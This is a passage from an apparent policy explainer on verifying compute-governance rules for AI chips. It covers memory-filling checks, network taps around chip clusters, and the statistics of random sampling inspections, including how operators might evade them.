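| Device keys in the AI chips | Operator | Explain traffic and results that don't match the forged reports |

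Some checks need no secret. Cankaya suggests filling a server's memory with random data and asking for randomly chosen pieces at short notice. If the server returns them faster than it could fetch them from elsewhere, its memory must be full of random data, with no room for a hidden model. The check works even if others know the random data. Filling the memory of a few hundred AI chips might take tens of minutes, so a verifier couldn't do this very often.

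The system doesn't rely on a secret, but it takes a lot of organisation. Two computers must produce exactly the same result from the same work, so the operator needs to record details such as how many requests the chip processed together. Taps are easiest to install for groups of chips that run finished models, because these groups exchange relatively little data with the outside. For a large training run, the boundary may have to enclose the whole cluster. An operator could try to get data past the taps by radio or through the power lines, so the building needs sensors and filters. The system would not detect a data centre that the verifier doesn't know about.

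Guards and taps are not practical for every rule. They make sense at a site with 100,000 chips but not for eight exported chips in a rented room. For small, scattered buyers, an export regulator would probably have to choose between a signed location check and a visit.

### What 300 inspections can find

Inspectors can visit a random sample of chips instead of all of them. If an owner has altered 1 percent of his chips, the chance that 300 reliable random checks all miss is 0.99³⁰⁰, or 4.9 percent, which gives the 95 percent chance of detection mentioned earlier. The same number of checks is enough for 10,000 chips or a million, so sampling is especially efficient for large fleets.

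More generally, if the owner has altered a share *f* of the chips and each check detects an alteration with probability *r*, the inspector needs about 3/(*f·r*) checks for a 95 percent chance of finding at least one altered chip. Cheating that needs only a few chips is therefore hard to find. If an owner has altered two chips out of 10,000 to bridge two clusters, 300 checks have only a 6 percent chance of including either one, and the inspector would have to check about 7,800 chips to raise that to 95 percent.

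False alarms matter as much as misses. If one seal in a hundred is damaged by accident, 300 checks have a 95 percent chance of finding a damaged seal even if nobody has cheated. The inspector then needs a second test to distinguish accidents from attacks. The inspector must also choose the chips without warning and account for any that are missing, because, as Petrie and Aarne note, an owner might report altered chips as lost. If the verifier accepts a 1 percent loss without question, the owner can hide every altered chip in this example.

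Inspection can't detect a key copied without visible damage, because *r* is then zero. If the owner only timed the chip's signatures, for instance, the chip is unchanged and the evidence of the theft is on another computer. Checking all 10,000 chips would reveal no more than checking 300.

Sampling becomes useful again if the inspector looks for broken rules instead of stolen keys. For a location rule, the inspector can pick 300 serial numbers at random and ask to see those chips within the hour. If the owner has shipped 1 percent of his chips abroad, there is a 95 percent chance that at least one of the 300 will be missing, no matter how many keys he has copied. A rule on computing is harder to check this way, because an AI chip keeps no visible trace of what it computed last month. The inspector has to sample records of the work instead, and those records have to come from something other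 than the chip's signature.
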